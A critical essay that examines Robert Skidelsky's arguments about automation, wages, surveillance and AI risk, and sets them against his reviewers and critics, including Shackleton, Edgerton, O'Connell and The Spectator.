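### Skidelsky's indirect answers

Skidelsky does not seem to have replied to the Institute, but he presented its argument himself in *The AI road to serfdom?* in February 2019. In his account, power looms replace weavers, clothes become cheaper, and people buy more clothes and other things, which creates new jobs. He added that workers' real incomes then rise without trade unions, minimum wages or redistribution, as long as competition for work does not push down their pay.

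He doubted that this condition would hold. If automation spreads through many industries at once, more displaced workers compete for fewer jobs, and their pay may fall by as much as prices or more. Retraining might help, but he thought it would take too long and that people would compete for badly paid jobs in the meantime. That December, he put the point about time more strongly in *Economic possibilities for ourselves*, writing that retraining a workforce will inevitably take longer than automating an economy.

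In *The economic consequences of automation* (2019), Skidelsky questioned whether prices would fall soon enough, or at all. People who lose their jobs cut their spending straight away. If prices take longer to fall, businesses lose customers and dismiss more workers. He thought a series of such shocks could add up to long-term unemployment. And where a few large firms dominate a market, they may keep the savings from automation as profit. Shackleton would answer that high profits attract new competitors, so the outcome depends largely on how easily new firms can enter the market.

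Skidelsky also argued in that column that new products create jobs, whereas better ways of making existing products only destroy them. That is too strong. In Ricardo's example, half the stocking-makers lose their jobs because output per worker quadruples but sales only double. If stockings became so cheap that sales rose fivefold, the trade would need a quarter more workers than before.

Skidelsky's argument about speed goes back to his December 2017 column, *Racing the Machine*. The consultancy McKinsey had estimated that 400 million to 800 million people would need to find new occupations by 2030. Skidelsky thought new jobs had kept up with losses in the past because technology changed more slowly. He saw a dilemma for governments, since faster automation destroys more jobs but also brings the benefits sooner.

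His evidence that the losses would be large was weaker. In February 2019 he cited estimates that automation would soon eliminate between 9 and 47 per cent of jobs. Shackleton explains why such estimates differ so much. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who arrived at 47 per cent for the United States, judged whole occupations. Researchers for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks individual workers do and arrived at 9 per cent. Both figures are estimates of the share of jobs at high risk because machines could in principle do them. They are not forecasts of how many jobs employers will cut, which also depends on costs, regulation and what customers will accept.

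By the end of 2019 Skidelsky was more cautious. He wrote that history supported the optimists and that it was premature to treat insecure work as the first stage of mass redundancy. Western companies had so far cut costs mostly by moving work to countries with cheaper labour, not by replacing people with machines. But he still thought that automation had pushed more workers into less skilled jobs, and that the mere possibility of it might be holding down wages.

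One of Skidelsky's objections would apply even if pay kept up with productivity. In the 2017 column he accused McKinsey of confusing efficiency with improvement, since a machine can make something at lower cost without making people's lives better. He asked whether a world in which people race machines to produce ever more consumer goods is worth having. In its argument, the Adam Smith Institute measures people's gains by how much they can consume, so it does not answer this objection. Like his dispute with Horn over leisure, the objection depends on there being a standard of the good life apart from what people choose to buy.

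## Reviews of The Machine Age and his later answers

Skidelsky complains throughout *The Machine Age* that people confuse efficiency with improvement. He traced the confusion to what the essayist Thomas Carlyle in 1829 called the "mechanical philosophy", the view that the world works like a machine. Employers were the first to apply it to people, dividing work into small tasks and treating workers as machine parts. Governments and technology companies then began to watch and manage people outside work in the same way. Now engineers want either to replace people with better machines or to change people until they fit the machines. The American trade magazine Publishers Weekly quoted his fear "that we become as stupid as robots".

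In *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?*, a lecture at the Brompton Oratory in London, Skidelsky (2024) imagined a worker whose goggles show every step in making a pair of shoes. Anyone with ordinary dexterity could make an acceptable pair, but he thought it would be odd to say that such a worker knew how to make shoes. He also pointed out that London taxi drivers who rely on satellite navigation no longer have to learn the city's streets by heart, and that doctors read print-outs where they once had to know their patients. He admitted that new machines also force people to learn new skills. His worry that machines make people less capable is reasonable. The goggles only make a skill unnecessary for earning a living, but few people keep up a difficult skill they never need.

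Skidelsky does not seem to have replied directly to any of the book's reviewers. He returned to the subject in several lectures and an interview up to July 2025, but did not mention the reviewers.

### A book about books

David Edgerton's review for the Literary Review, *Human Says No*, agreed that people need help criticising technology's boosters. But he thought Skidelsky had written a book about books, not machines. Most of the works Skidelsky discussed, from Plato to Keynes, are not about machines either, and Edgerton did not find him particularly insightful about them.

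Others had similar complaints. In his New Statesman review, *The techno-optimist fallacy*, Mark O'Connell (2023) objected to the long plot summaries of *Brave New World*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*. Luka Murphy (2024) pointed out in the Catholic Herald that the book covers the entire economic and political history of China and India in a single chapter. Publishers Weekly called the book "meandering". Kirkus called it "scattershot" but liked the economic history better than the parts on AI.

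Skidelsky anticipated this criticism in his preface, dated June 2023, where he called the book "over-ambitious" and admitted that he had only scratched the surface of much of the specialist literature. He also wrote that his main subject was how the West came to dream of reaching utopia through science, so readers who wanted a history of machines have more reason to complain about the title than about the contents.

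That does not fully answer Edgerton's objection, though. Skidelsky believed that technology is a system of ideas, and that people can choose their machines only if they understand this. To show that, he needed cases where an idea changed what engineers built or how employers used it. One good case was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer whose "scientific management" Henry Ford adopted in his factories, and O'Connell thought this part of the book was among its best. A summary of Orwell's plot is not such a case, because it shows only what a novelist feared.

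Skidelsky continued to use the method Edgerton had criticised, and a later lecture is a strong example. In *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, given at Bard College in New York State, Skidelsky (2024) told the early history of the computer largely through *The MANIAC*, a 2023 novel by Benjamin Labatut. He also took a remark by the physicist Richard Feynman from the novel, although Labatut wrote its monologues himself, in the voices of real scientists.

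Some reviewers valued the book's breadth. Anjalika Bardalai (2024), writing for the Society of Professional Economists, found parts of it cursory and repetitive but praised its treatment of work. She thought Skidelsky thoroughly refuted the reassuring claim that training will let workers move up to better tasks while machines do the menial ones. But she questioned his belief that most people work partly to do something worthwhile, because if jobs are getting worse, as he argued, more people may come to see work only as a way to earn money.

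The AI researcher Erik Larson was more enthusiastic. Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025) quotes his view that the problems Skidelsky raised are "civilizational, not technological". Larson thought Skidelsky was right to offer understanding instead of prescriptions.

### Did he think superintelligence was impossible?

In The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023), the reviewer took Skidelsky to believe that nobody can build a superintelligent computer, based on one sentence from the book: "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being." The reviewer replied that science has not shown this, arguing that true AI does not yet exist and that the only science of it is what the people trying to build it are now drafting.

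The meaning of Skidelsky's sentence depends on what "such a being" refers to, and the reviewer quoted the sentence without the words before it. Other passages in the book make it unlikely that he was ruling out super-intelligence altogether. In the glossary, Skidelsky wrote that super-intelligence was "as yet only in contemplation" but might enslave or destroy people if realised. O'Connell quotes another passage, in which Skidelsky criticised techno-utopians for being too entranced to propose shutting AI down before it reaches super-intelligence. He would have had little reason to make this criticism if he thought super-intelligence could never happen.

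He may have meant that nobody can build a conscious machine, or that nobody can build a perfectly benevolent one. The Brompton lecture fits the first reading better. In it he said that an artificial brain might copy everything a human brain does without being human, because he did not think the mind could be reduced to the brain. On this view, a machine with no inner life could still outperform people at every task and be dangerous.

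Skidelsky was worried about AI when the review appeared. Twelve days earlier, he told the audience at his book launch that the makers of AI risked losing control of it "sooner rather than later". A month after the review, he wrote in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* that an AI-induced apocalypse "seems increasingly plausible".

He gave two main pieces of evidence in the column. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had warned that an AI might learn to improve itself repeatedly and begin to set its own goals. OpenAI's board had also dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because it feared that AI could lead to human extinction, but he returned within days. Schmidt's warning is an opinion, and the board said publicly that it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. If the reports were right, the episode shows how easily commercial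 pressure can override caution, but not that anyone can build a superintelligence.

AI has become far more capable since 2023, so anyone who did mean that machines can never outthink people would find that much harder to defend in 2026. This progress does not settle whether a machine can be conscious. Larson approached the matter from the opposite side to The Spectator's reviewer, arguing that there is no evidence of machines "coming alive" and that fears of an AI apocalypse draw on old myths. But a machine with enough power and a badly chosen goal can do harm without coming alive.

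The Spectator's reviewer was more convincing about Skidelsky's scientific mistakes. Skidelsky wrote that ancient Greece produced philosophers, not scientists, although Greeks measured the distance to the Moon. He also claimed that technology since the eighteenth century no longer imitates nature at all. The reviewer pointed to the Wright brothers, who studied gliding buzzards, and to neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain. Skidelsky's own glossary contradicts this claim by describing deep learning as mimicking the brain.

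The glossary contains other slips. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, appears as "George Moore". Skidelsky also wrote that semiconductors let electricity through in only one direction, which is true of a diode but not of semiconductors in general. At Bard he defined generative AI as AI that can think for itself, but the term means systems that produce text, images or other content. He also said the mathematician Kurt Gödel had shown that no formal system can be both complete and consistent, although Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. These errors don't affect what Skidelsky wrote about wages or power, but they are a reason to be wary of what he says about how the machines work.

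The reviewer rated Skidelsky's economics much more highly. The reviewer concedes that new jobs do eventually appear, but says the transition has sometimes taken up to a century. That is more than two working lives, so a laid-off steelworker may never benefit.

### Companies, the state and surveillance

O'Connell thought Skidelsky was right to warn about Silicon Valley, but his main objection was that Skidelsky was too cautious to criticise capitalism seriously. His best example was Skidelsky's treatment of Shoshana Zuboff, who argues in her work on "surveillance capitalism" that technology companies make money by gathering data about people's lives and using it to predict and shape what they do.

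Skidelsky introduced Zuboff's ideas through another writer's summary in the London Review of Books and dismissed them for relying on the Marxist view that the state ultimately serves capital. He considered the state "a much more powerful and sinister agent of surveillance" than the platforms, and harder to break up or regulate. O'Connell wondered how closely Skidelsky had read Zuboff.

Andrei Rogobete, of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, made the opposite complaint in the centre's review, *‘The Machine Age’ by Robert Skidelsky*. He wrote that Skidelsky treated technology almost entirely as a tool of capitalist exploitation and underplayed its benefits, such as better working conditions. The book partly supports both men. Skidelsky named capitalism as the chief cause of technology's unstoppable growth, but he denied that abolishing it would make technology humane. He wrote that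 the real opposition was "between humans and humanity", apparently meaning between actual people and the ideal that reformers want to turn them into.

His main example of such reform was the Soviet Union, which had no capitalists. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects socialism to solve the problem, but a weak one to Zuboff, because a government can be dangerous without making the companies' business any less dangerous. Skidelsky (2024) repeated the passage about capitalism unchanged in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, a year after O'Connell's review.

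Skidelsky changed what he said about the state. At the Brompton Oratory he called the debate over whether governments or companies are the greater threat "largely (though not entirely)" a sham battle, because both use the same technology and usually cooperate. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that the state was much more sinister than companies. It also concedes part of O'Connell's point, though there is no evidence that O'Connell prompted the change.

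An example he had given a few months earlier fits the newer view. Skidelsky (2024), in *Robert Skidelsky on Keynes, AI, the future of work, and more*, an interview with Project Syndicate, cited the British Post Office, which wrongly accused hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft because of faulty accounting software. The state owns the Post Office, and a private company, Fujitsu, supplied the software. But the damage came from managers and courts believing the computer over the sub-postmasters, much more than from spying. This bears out his remark in the same interview that only "moral idiots" will accept the judgment of algorithms as infallible.

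By 2025 Skidelsky was harsher about rich men in technology. In *Humans and Machines: Heaven or Hell?*, he wrote that the control of mass media by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and a few others threatened free speech. He also described how police had arrested his daughter-in-law's 75-year-old mother at a protest connected with the banned group Palestine Action and held her overnight. Police have always been able to arrest protesters, so the case shows little about technology, but it illustrates why he had thought the state more dangerous than companies, which cannot lock anyone up. He never returned to Zuboff's argument in these later texts, and O'Connell's criticism of how he handled it still stands.

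### The Frankenstein lecture

The Spectator's reviewer also said that Skidelsky did not take seriously the people who think their own work on AI might kill everyone, and merely pointed out how religious they sound. Skidelsky discussed them at greater length in his Bard lecture of November 2024, where he compared three Frankensteins: Mary Shelley's, the mathematician John von Neumann, and today's transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits.

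Von Neumann interested Skidelsky as a man who did terrible things for good reasons. Von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb to save the world from Hitler, and later built a computer that was first used in designing the hydrogen bomb. He also wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. Skidelsky granted that von Neumann could have said in his defence that the fear of mutual destruction had prevented nuclear war for some seventy years.

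Skidelsky thought the transhumanists had reasoned their way into the same trap. By his account, they start from the view that the best action is the one that produces the most value in the long run. They believe that nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so they count the future for far more than the present. They then identify value with intelligence. On this view, superintelligent machines could create the most value, spreading through space long after people had gone, and living human beings would matter only as a means to that end.

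A reader can accept the first half of this argument without the second. Someone can care about future generations precisely because they will be human, and want to protect them from machines. Skidelsky also claimed that transhumanists would never stop AI in time, and quoted as proof the philosopher Toby Ord's statement that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be a catastrophe in itself. But a person may oppose freezing all technology for ever and still want to halt one dangerous kind of research.

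His other argument was that moral rules cannot make a superintelligence safe, because people do not agree on what the rules should be. But almost everyone would accept a rule against killing the human race. He passed over the harder problem of making sure that a machine more capable than its makers would follow even a rule that everyone accepts.

In the middle of this account he said it was "more than likely" that people would be able to design superintelligent AIs, and soon. He may have been speaking for the transhumanists, so it is unclear whether he believed this himself. He concluded, in his own voice, that people should worry about the AIs that exist or that engineers already know how to make, not about conscious ones. This answers The Spectator's objection better than any forecast could, because the danger he described does not depend on superintelligence being possible.

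### Stopping AI, and the soldiers who want it

On human extinction, Skidelsky said in the 2024 interview that AI could worsen existing threats such as nuclear weapons and global warming. He proposed stopping all investment in developing AI except for "specially sanctioned purposes", such as relieving suffering.

The exception is wide, since developers of medical AI and many others could claim it. At his book launch, he had named medicine as a reason nobody would switch AI off. At Bard, he asked whether governments could limit science to cases of indisputable benefit, and admitted that every benefit has drawbacks. He did not say who would do the sanctioning. He expected a disaster to come before any government took such a step.

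In the interview he again recommended a basic income for everyone, funded by taxing the wealthy. "Heaven or Hell?" proposed replacement incomes for people whose jobs had shrunk, which would cost far less. He put Britain's population at 70 million and its average income at around £30,000, and repeated a claim that AI could replace up to eight million British workers within ten years. Paying each of those workers £15,000 a year would cost £120 billion, or about 6 per cent of the country's total income. Paying everyone the same amount would cost half the country's total income, before subtracting what people returned in tax. Skidelsky did not estimate what either scheme would cost or how much his wealth taxes would raise. Neither scheme would replace the sense of purpose that he says people get from work.

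"Heaven or Hell?" also partly answers Rogobete's complaint about technology's benefits. Skidelsky again credited machinery with the long rise in population and incomes, and he mentioned an AI that might predict the onset of 1,000 diseases. But he then dismissed such gains by saying that quality of life matters more than length, and claimed that innovation now adds only small improvements. A patient whose doctors catch a cancer early would not consider that a small improvement, and would probably live better as well as longer.

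Military AI frightened him most. He wrote that much of the technology came out of war or preparation for it. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park helped to create the computer, and ARPANET, an American defence project, led to the internet. He expected defence and intelligence services to become a key source of money for AI as Europe rearms, and to decide what kind gets built. As in 2023, he thought military rivalry would defeat any attempt to hold AI back.

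Skidelsky thought AI was harder to control than earlier weapons that hostile countries had agreed to limit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas, and later treaties restricted nuclear weapons. He considered these precedents but argued that inspectors could identify those weapons, whereas AI has spread into drones, hacking, intelligence and command. Inspection is also difficult because much the same image-recognition software can be used to find tumours or military targets.

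This argument is good for small systems but weaker for the largest, which need big data centres and many specialised chips that inspectors could count. He also overrated inspection. The Geneva Protocol provided for none, yet Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other's troops in the Second World War, partly because each feared retaliation. The same fear may restrain the use of AI weapons, but it gives governments a reason to keep building them. His plan to stop nearly all investment in AI would therefore need the consent of the governments he thought least likely to give it.
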